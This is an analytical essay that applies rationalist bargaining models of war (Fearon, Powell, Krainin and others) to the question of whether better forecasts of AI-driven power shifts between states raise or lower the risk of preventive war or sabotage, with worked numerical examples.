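# Do better forecasts of AI-driven power shifts make preventive war more or less likely?

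## Why a rival's expected rise can be a reason to fight

Preventive war is the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up its logic as "better now than later". A state that expects to lose relative power fights while its chances are still good, because it fears worse terms, or a worse war, once the rival has grown. Leaders can't observe a power shift that hasn't happened yet, so they base the decision on a forecast of how strong the rival will become, and when.

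A more credible forecast of a rival's rise strengthens both the case for negotiating and the case for fighting, so its effect on the danger of war is not obvious. A government that learns from a source it trusts that a rival will dominate it within a few years could reasonably open negotiations at once, since it will never again have as much to bargain with. It could also reasonably conclude that now is its last chance to win a war.

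Artificial intelligence (AI) raises this question because many people expect it to shift national power greatly and suddenly. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, US policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, was imminent and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. Analysts call such dominance a decisive strategic advantage. It could come fast, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, because a small lead could widen quickly once AI systems do AI research. The gains are also hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the emergence of AGI may be neither a distinct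 event nor observable. It still urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on the report titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider a preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms.

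### Why war is a puzzle

Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence it produced. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. On this view, an explanation has to show what kept the two sides from finding a deal that both preferred, not just that war looked attractive to some leader.

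In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 if they agree on how. Either can instead choose to fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player (half of $100, minus $20), and neither should accept less. But any split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. Not knowing who would win doesn't prevent a deal, because the players agree on the odds.

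The result requires that the two sides can divide the stake and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country. Some stakes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but Fearon replies that states can usually even things out by adding money or bringing in other issues. Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even when the stake is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. The obstacle is that states cannot bind themselves to keep these agreements.

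Consider two states that dispute a region which yields income every year. If they fight, the winner keeps the region for good, but both suffer losses from the war. Today each has about an even chance of winning, so both do better by sharing the income roughly equally than by fighting. However, one of them, the rising state, has an AI programme that may tilt the odds heavily in its favour within a few years. The other is called the declining state because it would become weaker relative to its rival, even if its army stayed the same size.

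### What keeps states from settling

One thing that can prevent a deal is private information. If each player in the $100 game is sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Fearon borrows an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi to ask how this could happen. Rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate, so if two rational governments disagree about their chances, at least one must know something that the other does not. (Governments may also simply reason badly, and Fearon suspects that this is often the better explanation.)

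Sharing information may not settle a disagreement about relative strength. Each side gains in bargaining by exaggerating its strength, so the other has reason to discount what it hears. Disclosure can also destroy the advantage it reveals. Fearon notes that before the war of 1904, Japan could not persuade Russia of the quality of its forces by announcing it, and that explaining how it planned to win might have prevented its victory.

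The commitment problem is a different obstacle, and it remains even when neither state has secrets. Suppose the two states in the example agree on today's odds and on exactly how far those odds will move. The rising state does not want a war while it is relatively weak, so it offers the other a generous share of the income now and in every later year. The declining state has no reason to believe the promise about later years. Once the odds have moved, the rising state can demand most of the income, and the declining state will give way because it would probably lose a war over it. No authority above the two states can enforce the earlier promise. The rising state can hand over all of this year's income, but that will not make up for the declining state's smaller share in later years if the coming shift is large enough compared with the costs of war.

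Fearon observes that the declining state has a matching weakness, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, it would keep its bargaining power and have no need to fight now.

War happens here partly because the two sides agree about their relative power. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, whether or not it expects an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on oil. The rising state need not be especially greedy or dishonest, because its new strength gives it a reason to ask for more, and both sides can see that in advance.

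Better information therefore helps with one obstacle but may not help with the other, and it can even make war more likely. Powell points out that some pairs of states would fight even if each fully knew the other's strength and aims, and such states come to see war as more likely the more they learn. In 1939, after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy. The case shows that learning more about an adversary can leave the cause of a war in place, but it is an imperfect guide to forecasts of power because Britain was learning mainly what Hitler wanted and only partly how strong Germany would become.

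Forecasts of AI often involve a third situation, in which neither government knows whether the rising state's programme will produce overwhelming military power, a modest gain or nothing much. Both have read the same research and put the same odds on each outcome. This shared uncertainty differs from private information because neither side has a secret for inspectors or diplomats to reveal. Only more research, better forecasting or time can reduce it. It also differs from the plain commitment problem, in which both sides know what shift is coming.

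Shared uncertainty does not cause war by itself, because the two sides can still bargain over agreed odds, as they can when the outcome of a battle is uncertain. It matters because it may accompany a commitment problem. The declining state then has to weigh the certain harm of a war today against a mere chance of a bad future. Levy calls preventive war a gamble, but says that inaction is one too. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from the research organisation RAND, says in its abstract that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially powerful, but might also discourage leaders from running great risks over an unclear danger. A more precise forecast could calm the declining state if the predicted shift is small, or alarm it if the shift is large.

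In practice, shared uncertainty, private information and commitment problems can occur together. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether AI can yield a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. The first is mostly shared uncertainty, since American laboratories do not know the answer either. The second involves private information, because those laboratories know more than foreigners do about their own progress. On the third, Patell and Guest note that officials change, and that the same officials may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach. Even complete honesty from Washington today would therefore not solve the commitment problem.

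### Prevention, pre-emption and strikes short of war

A pre-emptive strike responds to an attack that the other side seems about to launch. Levy distinguishes it from preventive war by motive. A government that pre-empts believes war is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. A government that acts preventively could remain at peace for now, but uses force because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Fearon compares the pre-emptive case to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. They would have this incentive to shoot first even if neither ever expected to become a better shot. Pre-emption also relies on signs of an imminent attack, such as reports of troops moving to the border, while prevention relies on a prediction that may reach years ahead.

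Scholars disagree about how often preventive motives lead to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon cites, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy finds preventive reasoning in many decisions for war but knows of no case in which it was enough on its own to cause one. Britain did not fight to stop the United States from overtaking it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

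Preventive action can stop short of war. Israel struck an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. According to Levy, the case for a limited strike depends on whether it would set the programme back, how soon the target could rebuild, and how the target would respond. If the target retaliates, a limited strike can grow into a full war.

Levy's definition covers only military force, not covert action. Karl Mueller uses a wider definition in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He includes means ranging from missile strikes to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, and the possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the AI models themselves and the people who build them. The wider definition suits AI better because covert sabotage harms the attacker less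 than a war would, at least if it stays hidden. A government that would never start a war over a doubtful forecast might therefore still corrupt a rival's software because of one.

### The four properties of a forecast

A forecast of a power shift can improve in one respect but not others. Four properties of the forecast matter: how large a shift it predicts, when it predicts the shift will happen, how certain it is, and who believes it.

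The size of a power shift is how far it will change the odds of winning a war, and with them the terms of any later deal. Levy expects larger shifts to create stronger incentives for war, and permanent shifts to be more dangerous than temporary ones. A limited shift can also be dangerous if it carries the rival across an important threshold, and acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. In 1904 Japan worried about a different threshold, the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which would let Russia bring far more force to East Asia. A forecast of AI technology is different from a forecast of power, though the two are easy to confuse. CNAS stresses that a state would gain nothing from AGI until it applied the technology to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that the attempt might fail.

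The expected date of a power shift limits how long the declining state can wait. German military leaders in 1914 were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought alone, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together. If the date is distant, the declining state has time to build up arms, look for allies or seek an agreement with the rival. Levy suggests that leaders who do not know how far a rival will rise may take a fast rise as a sign of a large one.

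"Certainty" can mean several things. A precise forecast gives a narrow range of outcomes or dates, but it is accurate only if it proves right. Intelligence agencies also state their confidence in a judgement, based on the quality of their evidence, separately from the probability they assign. An agency can have high confidence that the chance of a breakthrough is one in five, or low confidence that it is nine in ten.

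A rival's expected rise gives leaders a reason to fight only if they believe it will happen. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about progress towards AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress. Patell and Guest likewise warn that adversaries may take extreme action if they perceive American AI as a severe threat, even if a decisive strategic advantage is technically impossible. They cite research on how Chinese military analysts responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

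If only the declining state expects a shift in power, the rising state may see no reason to offer concessions and may misread its rival's alarm as aggression. Sharing the forecast clears up that misunderstanding, provided each state knows the other believes it, but doesn't make the rising state's promises any easier to believe.

### Forecasting and detection

Detection establishes that a programme exists and how far it has got, while forecasting estimates what it will lead to. For example, analysts can detect a reactor from an aerial photograph, but they have to forecast when its owner could have a bomb and what the bomb would let the owner demand from its neighbours.

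The two tasks are fairly similar for nuclear weapons, since the facilities are distinctive and everybody knows roughly what a bomb does. They are further apart for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contribute to Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or producing a system of military value. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI with any precision.

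Better detection mainly reduces private information, because it reveals facts that one side already knows. Forecasting is needed to reduce uncertainty that both sides share. If the United States and China opened every data centre to each other's inspectors, each would learn how much computing power the other had, but both would still have to guess how useful it would be in five years.

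## Step one: test whether a certain shift is large enough for a strike to pay

The simplest forecast to analyse is a perfect one, in which both states know exactly how far power will shift and when, and each knows that the other knows. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that states which agree about their relative power are very unlikely to fight each other, but the commitment problem can still lead these two to war. Fearon modelled this problem formally, and Powell later worked out the general condition behind it. An analyst can use that condition to test whether a predicted shift is large enough to make a strike worthwhile.

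### A worked example

In this example, two states dispute a region that yields income worth 1 every year. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Fearon or Powell. Both states care somewhat less about the future than the present, so they value next year's income at only 0.9 times as much as the same income today, where 0.9 is the discount factor. All the income from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10.

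The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 if it fought this year. From next year on, its chance of winning will be p2. The winner of a war keeps the region for good, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 1 whenever it happens. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state.

To find the best that peace could offer it, start with next year, when the shift has already happened. The rising state will then win a war with probability 1 − p2, so fighting will be worth 10 × (1 − p2) − 1 to it, and it will not accept less. The declining state can hope for whatever is left of the 10, which comes to 10 × p2 + 1. (The extra 1 is the cost that the rising state saves by not fighting.) Seen from today, this is worth 0.9 as much. In the meantime the rising state can hand over the whole of this year's income, which is worth 1. The best possible peace is therefore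 worth

1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 + 1).

This is less than 5 whenever p2 is below about 0.34. Below this level of future power, called the strike threshold, the declining state does better by fighting now. If its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.4, the best peace is worth 5.5 and the two sides can settle. If it will fall to 0.3, the best peace is worth 4.6 and the declining state attacks.

War is wasteful even in the second case. The rising state gets 3 from fighting now (0.4 × 10 − 1), but would get 5.4 from peace even after giving up the whole first year's income. It would be willing to pay the other side the missing 0.4, but it has nothing more to give this year, and because of the commitment problem the other side can't rely on a promise to pay later.

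So a rising state could avoid the war if it had more to hand over at the start. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, lists access to capital markets and aid from third parties as possible sources. In the case above, a loan of 0.4 would be enough. The same model implies that bad economic times are dangerous because they leave less income for buying off the other side.

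### The shift has to exceed what peace saves

Powell's general condition compares two quantities. One is the size of the shift, measured by how much the rising state gains in fighting value if it waits. The other is the surplus, meaning the total stakes minus what the two sides would get between them by fighting. War follows if the shift over one period is larger than the surplus. In symbols, with δ for the discount factor, B for the total stakes, and R and D for what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting, the condition is

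δR(next year) − R(now) > B − [R(now) + D(now)].

In the example, the surplus is 10 − (3 + 5) = 2, the combined cost of the war. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.3, fighting next year will be worth 6 to the rising state, or 5.4 in today's terms. That is 2.4 more than the 3 it could get by fighting now. This gain exceeds the surplus, so no settlement can hold. If the chance will fall only to 0.4, the gain is 1.5 and a settlement is possible.

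Powell finds the same mechanism outside preventive war, in models of coups, long civil wars and parties that lock in wasteful policies before they lose office. He also applies it to pre-emption. If striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and this is itself a sudden shift in power.

Powell's condition for preventive war is simpler when the states are very patient. Let d be the fraction of the stakes that a war destroys, and let Δ be the fall in the declining state's chance of winning. War is certain if Δ × (1 − d) is greater than d. If a war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a fifth, the fall has to exceed 25 points. If it would destroy half or more, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat does not justify a strike, which is why it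 matters so much how destructive a war between nuclear powers would be.

### What moves the threshold

The table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time. A higher threshold means a smaller loss of power is enough to justify a strike.

| Assumption | Strike threshold |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.34 |
| War costs each side 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.45 |
| War costs each side 2 | 0.13 |
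| Discount factor of 0.8 (less patient) | 0.05 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 (more patient) | 0.48 |
| Rising state makes the offers | 0.54 |

A costlier war makes fighting now less attractive, and it also makes the rising state willing to concede more later, because that state wants to avoid the cost too. Once the cost to each side exceeds about 2.6, or roughly a quarter of everything at stake, no shift is large enough to make a strike worthwhile.

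Peace can also be expensive, because a state may have to keep an army strong enough to deter its rival, and most models leave out that cost. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into a form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed deterrence would work but wondered whether the country could afford it. In the example, if the declining state had to spend 0.05 a year on deterrence that a war would make unnecessary, the threshold would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

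Patience makes a strike more attractive, because a strike gives up some income now to secure a larger share of all later income. Part of the effect in the table comes from treating the cost of war as a single payment, which is a smaller fraction of the total stakes when a state values future income more. If the cost stays at a tenth of the total stakes instead, the threshold moves less, from 0.28 at a discount factor of 0.8 to 0.37 at 0.95.

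That choice matters for how alarming the theory is. Fearon's own model uses a one-off cost. Write r1 and r2 for the rising state's chance of winning now and later, and c for the declining state's cost of war. Fearon finds that the declining state attacks if

δ × r2 − r1 > c × (1 − δ)².

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and almost any lasting shift becomes a reason for war. Powell objects to the same feature in a related model of Fearon's, where the losses from fighting become practically negligible for very patient states. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war permanently destroys a share of the benefits, in which case only large shifts are dangerous. That assumption seems right for a major war, which would leave less to divide for decades. For a brief act of sabotage, assuming a one-time loss may be more accurate.

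The last row of the table concerns bargaining after the shift. The 0.34 threshold applies if the declining state still gets the best terms its rival would tolerate. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and offers only as much as the declining state could get by fighting. In the example, that is 10 × p2 − 1, which raises the threshold to 0.54. A fall of six or seven points from 0.6 would be enough to make a strike worthwhile. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, the threshold is 0.44.

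Below 0.34, the two sides will fight however they bargain, and above 0.54, they can avoid war even if the rising state dictates terms. In between, the outcome depends on whether the rising state will take full advantage of its strength. An analyst can't determine that from a forecast of military power alone, and would also need to know what institutions, allies or habits might restrain the rising state once it is strong.

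This test treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell also describes a government that would gain from war even though its country would do better to settle. This can happen if victory would help the government stay in office and it can't trust its domestic rivals to share the benefits of peace. Such a government might fight over a shift below the threshold for the state as a whole.

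### Slow shifts that keep going

Speed matters because the rising state can make concessions only from the income it has before the shift is complete. Suppose again that the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but over two years, with a stop at 0.45. The rising state can then give up two years of income instead of one. The best possible peace is worth 1 + 0.9 to the declining state for those two years, plus 0.81 × 4 for everything after, or 5.14. Fighting is worth 5, so spreading the same loss of power over two years instead of one prevents the war.

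In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) shows that relatively slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist. He analyses shifts that play out over any number of periods and derives a condition that implies war in more cases than earlier work had found.

Extending the example shows why. If the decline continues at the same pace for a third year, the declining state's chance of winning goes from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.3 and finally 0.15. None of the three annual falls would justify a strike on its own. But the best peace gives the state three years of full income, worth 2.71, and then a future worth only about 1.82 in today's terms. The total, about 4.53, is less than the state expects from fighting at the start, so it prefers to fight then.

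The length of a forecast can therefore matter as much as its accuracy. A government that looked only one or two years ahead would see a decline it could accept. If its analysts then extended the forecast correctly by another year, the government would have a reason to attack. Krainin also finds that a shift may lead to war only after some delay, so the danger may remain even if the first few years are peaceful.

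### Are real shifts large enough?

Powell doubts that shifts are often large enough for a strike to pay. His later chapter notes that the condition seems to require a very large shift, and that the models are too general to fit precisely to real cases. States can also respond to a setback by spending more on arms, which should limit the shift, though a rival may be able to deter that spending. The best statistical support he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to restrict what their successors can do. Powell admits that we can infer little from this about places with weak institutions. Legislative rules allow a change of a few seats to turn a minority into a majority overnight, but no similar rules define military power.

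The worked example supports his doubts, because the declining state's chance of winning has to drop by about 26 percentage points in a single year to make a strike worthwhile. Ordinary differences in economic growth rarely change military prospects that fast. They could add up to as much over a decade or two, as Krainin's result implies, but the rising state would then have many years of income to compensate its rival.

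Copeland argues in *Cornell Studies in Security Affairs* that major wars usually begin with a dominant military power that expects to decline, since a rising state does better to wait until it is stronger. He contends that German leaders before both world wars waited until they saw their country's power starting to decline, and that declining powers also brought on the seven other major wars he counts before 1900. In his account, war becomes more likely when leaders see the decline as "both deep and inevitable".

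In the example, depth corresponds to a low p2, and inevitability to the assumption that the declining state can stop the shift only by fighting. Leaders who believe that reform or rearmament could restore their position have a reason to try those first. Copeland's cases are wars and crises, so they can show that decline often came before a major war, but not how often states declined deeply and accepted it.

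A foreseen shift can make war more likely even when it falls short of the threshold. In the example, with no shift, both sides would accept any peace worth between 5 and 7 to the declining state. If that state's chance of winning will fall to 0.4, the range shrinks to between 5 and 5.5. A settlement is still possible, but a small misjudgement of the other side's strength or resolve is now enough to prevent it. Fearon suggests that private information may be harder to overcome when there is less room for agreement. He reads 1914 in a similar way. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down over Serbia, so fear of Russia's growth did not cause the war by itself, but it made them much more willing to risk one.

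People who apply this reasoning to AI disagree mostly about the size of the shift. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it more likely than not that a country which alone developed superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. No treaty made beforehand could then restrain it, which would put p2 close to zero for everyone else. One reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, largely because he doubted that such AI could reliably disable a rival's nuclear forces. Another expected its military uses to appear gradually, behind what would look like a harmless commercial product. Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason, based on the model, is that a state with a monopoly is strong now and has a lot of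 power to lose.

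## Step two: replace the single prediction with a range

The threshold test treats next year's balance of power as known, but no government can forecast a rival's AI programme that accurately. At best, its analysts can list several possible outcomes and put rough odds on each, and the rival's own analysts may do no better.

In the running example, the declining state can still decide using the average of the possible outcomes. The best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 + 1), which simplifies to 1.9 + 9 × p2. This rises in a straight line with p2, so an even chance of 0.6 or 0.2 is worth as much as a certain 0.4. This assumes, for now, that both states put the same odds on each outcome and that neither has inside knowledge.

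### Two worked cases

In the first case, both states think the rival's programme is as likely to fail as to succeed. If it fails, the declining state's chance of winning stays at 0.6, and if it succeeds, the chance falls to 0.2. The average is 0.4, which is above the strike threshold of 0.34. Peace can be worth up to 5.5 and war is worth 5, so the declining state does not strike.

Suppose both states get a perfect forecast before the declining state has to decide. Half the time they learn that p2 will be 0.6, and they settle as before. The other half they learn that it will be 0.2. The best peace is then worth only 3.7, so the declining state attacks. The forecast raises the chance of war from zero to 50%.

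In the second case, both states see a 70% chance of the fall to 0.2. The average is 0.32, just below the threshold. Peace is worth at most 4.78 to the declining state, so it strikes, even though there is a 30% chance that its rival would never have grown stronger. A perfect forecast would prevent war in those cases, cutting the chance of war from 100% to 70%.

Better forecasts therefore raise the risk of war where leaders are calm (meaning only that the average outcome lies above the threshold) and lower it where leaders are already alarmed. This rule comes from the arithmetic of the example, not from the literature, though some published models come close to it.

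| Chance that p2 falls to 0.2 | Average p2 | Chance of war without the forecast | Chance of war with a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.52 | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0% | 60% |
| 70% | 0.32 | 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 100% | 90% |

The switch from calm to alarmed comes at about 64%, and forecasts have their largest effects near that point. At 63%, a perfect forecast raises the chance of war from zero to 63%, while at 65% it lowers the chance from 100% to 65%. Two analysts who almost agree about the rival's prospects could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether better forecasting raises the risk of war.

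A calm declining state would still want the forecast. In the first case, it can get at most 5.5 without the forecast. With it, the state gets 5 from war half the time and up to 7 from a settlement the other half, for an average of up to 6. On the same terms, the rising state's average falls from 4.5 to 3. Together the two states lose an average of 1, half of what they would lose in a war, but the rising state bears all of that loss.

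### The average and the spread

Two forecasts can have the same average but very different spreads. A forecast of 0.4 with certainty and a forecast with an even chance of 0.8 or zero lead to the same decision today, because only the average enters the comparison with war. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell likewise states his general condition in terms of the expected shift in each period. Some evidence suggests that the average also matters in practice. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson estimated how strong states could expect their rivals to become, and found that states with higher expected future power were more likely to be attacked.

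A better forecast can affect whether war occurs only if the possible values of p2 fall on both sides of the threshold. If p2 will be either 0.45 or 0.35, both values are above the threshold, so no forecast can cause a war. If p2 will be either 0.3 or 0.1, no forecast can prevent one. An analyst therefore needs to know the probability that p2 will end up below the threshold, as well as its average.

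Real forecasts are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time, whichever outcome is coming. In the first case, a warning that p2 will be 0.2 lowers the average to 0.28, so the declining state strikes. It strikes half the time, as it would with a perfect forecast, but one in five of its strikes hits a rival that was not going to get stronger. A forecast that is right only 60% of the time would have no effect, because the average after a warning would be 0.36, which is too high to prompt a strike.

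In the second case, the chance of war is 62% under the 80% forecast, compared with 70% under a perfect forecast. The 80% forecast sometimes falsely reassures leaders, who then keep the peace when the truth would have led them to war. More accuracy therefore does not always make war less likely, even when leaders are alarmed.

### Published models that come close

The nearest equivalent is the model in Bas and Schub's *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017). Most models of the commitment problem assume that states know what power shift is coming. In this one, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and take into account how uncertain those estimates are. Commitment problems still cause some wars in the model, but fewer than older models predict. Bas and Schub also find support for this in data on power shifts and wars between states.

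This result matches the half of the rule about calm leaders. Most governments are nowhere near attacking anyone, so uncertainty will mostly stop them from seeing a reason to start. But an average result is weak evidence about the few governments that already lean towards a strike, and the rule predicts the opposite effect for them.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows how new information can raise the risk of war even as it reduces uncertainty. In its model, one country demands a share of a prize, and the other accepts or fights. The second country knows the true odds of a war. The first initially treats every chance of victory between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then receives one noisy signal, such as the result of a skirmish or a spy's report. If a war would cost the two sides a combined fifth of the prize, Fey's formulas put the risk of war at 80% with no signal. Good news for the first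 country lowers the risk to about 67%, but bad news raises it to 84%. The first country reduces its demand after bad news, but not by enough to offset the greater likelihood that it faces a strong opponent.

Both signals narrow the first country's beliefs by the same amount, so the narrowing can't explain why one signal lowers the risk of war and the other raises it. Fey contrasts this with an earlier model by Reed, in which a smaller spread of beliefs makes war less likely if the average stays the same. But informative signals usually move the average too.

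Unlike in the worked example, the risk of war in Fey's model disappears once the first country has learned enough, because the model has no commitment problem.

The spread itself can also matter when two sides have to divide something before they know how strong one of them will be. In *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, Taylor (2024) models a government facing an opposing group whose military power is uncertain. The government chooses a division that guarantees peace when uncertainty is low, but prefers to risk war when it is high, and more uncertainty then makes fighting more likely. This is probably because a guarantee has to satisfy the group even at its strongest, so the government must give up more as the range widens. Here a narrower forecast could preserve peace even for a calm government.

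### Where the rule's assumptions fail

The rule assumes that leaders care only about averages, but many people prefer to avoid gambles. In the example, war is a bigger gamble than peace. The declining state ends up with 9 if it wins and −1 if it loses, while peace in the first case gives it 3.7 or 7.3. Ordinary caution therefore favours peace and makes alarm less common.

Leaders who especially fear the worst outcome may behave differently. Suppose the fall to 0.2 would also threaten the country's independence, a further harm worth 2 in today's terms that defeat in a war over the region would not bring. Peace in the first case is then worth 4.5 on average, and the declining state strikes. It would not have struck if it had been certain of 0.4, so the spread causes the war. A perfect forecast would halve the risk of war. An analyst who looked only at the average would have expected this government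 to stay at peace without the forecast, and would have expected the forecast to make war more likely.

Levy writes that leaders' attitudes to risk help determine how strong the preventive motive is. In Kim and Morrow's model, from *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), a shift in the expected outcome alone gives neither side a reason to fight, and war results because the two sides evaluate the changing risks differently. People also depart from averages when they give extra weight to outcomes that seem sure, which is called the certainty effect. Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) includes this effect in a model of preventive conflict and finds the greatest danger where a dominant state faces a weak but rising one. The dominant state can be nearly sure of winning today, so doubt about the future may make fighting now look more attractive.

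The rule also assumes that the declining state has only one chance to strike. If it will learn the truth next year and could still fight then on the same terms, it does better to wait in both cases, and will then attack half the time in the first and 70% of the time in the second. An early forecast would mainly change when a war happened and have little effect on whether it did.

*When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (Schub, 2020) makes a similar argument about uncertainty over who will lead the rival. The next leader might be less aggressive, which would make peace cheaper to maintain. As the broadcaster PRI (2021) explains the argument, a state that waits and turns out to be wrong has lost little, because the weapons it bought to deter the current leader will still be useful in a later war. That holds only if the state's military prospects don't get much worse while it waits.

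Dong (2024), in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty*, measured how uncertain states were about their rivals' future military power. Large expected shifts made war more likely, but less so when states were more uncertain about them. The simple rule does not predict this difference because it uses only the average expected shift. The chance to wait may also explain this finding, since states that expect to know more soon have a reason to hold back even when the average looks bad.

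A third assumption is that the two sides can bargain over the income from the region but not over the shift itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) extends the usual commitment-problem model by letting states negotiate over power. In the example, suppose a perfect forecast shows that p2 will be 0.2, and the rising state agrees to limit its programme so that p2 stays at 0.35. The best peace is then worth 5.05 to the declining state, slightly more than war, and leaves 4.95 for the rising state, which would get only 3 from fighting. Both sides prefer this to war, so a forecast that would otherwise have caused a war gives them a reason to agree on a limit, provided the declining state can check that its rival is keeping to it.

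Finally, the rule depends on stated odds matching the evidence. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that greater certainty about an opponent's military characteristics makes peace more likely when the available information justifies it. But leaders and advisers often claim more precision than they have, and this unwarranted certainty can make war more likely. Schub expects this error to be most common when the people who run a state's diplomacy don't help make the estimates, or when its leaders have no combat experience. The evidence comes from declassified documents Schub collected on Cold War crises involving the United States.

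In the first case, if an agency put the chance of the fall to 0.2 at 90% when the evidence supported only 50%, the average would drop to 0.24. The declining state would then always attack, and half its attacks would be against a rival whose programme was going to fail. With a perfect forecast, it would attack only half the time, when the rival's programme was going to succeed. In the second case, understating the chance of the fall would keep the peace but leave the declining state unprepared for a shift that was likely to come.

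### What the uncertainty is about

The worked cases cover only uncertainty about how strong the rival will become. Leaders may also be unsure what the rival has now, what it wants, how it would fight or who would help them, and these doubts can have different effects.

Doubt about a rival's capabilities or aims can push a state to escalate. A government that can't tell whether a military build-up is defensive may assume the worst and arm in response, and the rival may then do the same. Doubt about the rival's strategy or about outside support can make a state more careful. Before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine held exercises with only 8,500 troops, did not mobilise, and played down American warnings in public. Its leaders had reason to fear a coup or a limited attack in the east as much as a general invasion. Mobilising against an invasion could have damaged the economy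 and public confidence, which would have helped Russia if it was planning to overthrow the government from within. President Zelensky later said that openly warning the public would have cost $7 billion a month. Ukraine's leaders also did not know how much help the West would give them.

Ukraine's caution had other causes. Some officials did not believe that Russia would invade, and Ukraine was much weaker than Russia, so a strike would have been hard to justify whatever the forecast. Still, the case illustrates how doubt about allies reduces the value of fighting now. In the running example, suppose p2 will certainly fall to 0.3, which would normally lead to a strike. If the declining state's chance of winning today is 0.6 with allied help but only 0.4 without, and both are equally likely, war is worth 4 and the best peace is worth 4.6, so the declining state holds back. A firm promise of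 help would raise the value of war back to 5, and the declining state would attack.

Uncertainty about aims does not always lead to escalation either. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder models a declining state that can't tell whether its interests conflict with those of a rising one. In the model, limited containment, short of war, gives the rising state less reason to disguise its aims, so the declining state can learn more from its behavior. In *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (2017), Bils and Spaniel find that greater uncertainty about which policy an opponent prefers can make peace more likely. For uncertainty about war itself, Fey and Ramsay find in *Uncertainty and incentives in crisis bargaining* (2011) that results can depend on whether states are unsure about the costs of war or the chance of winning it.

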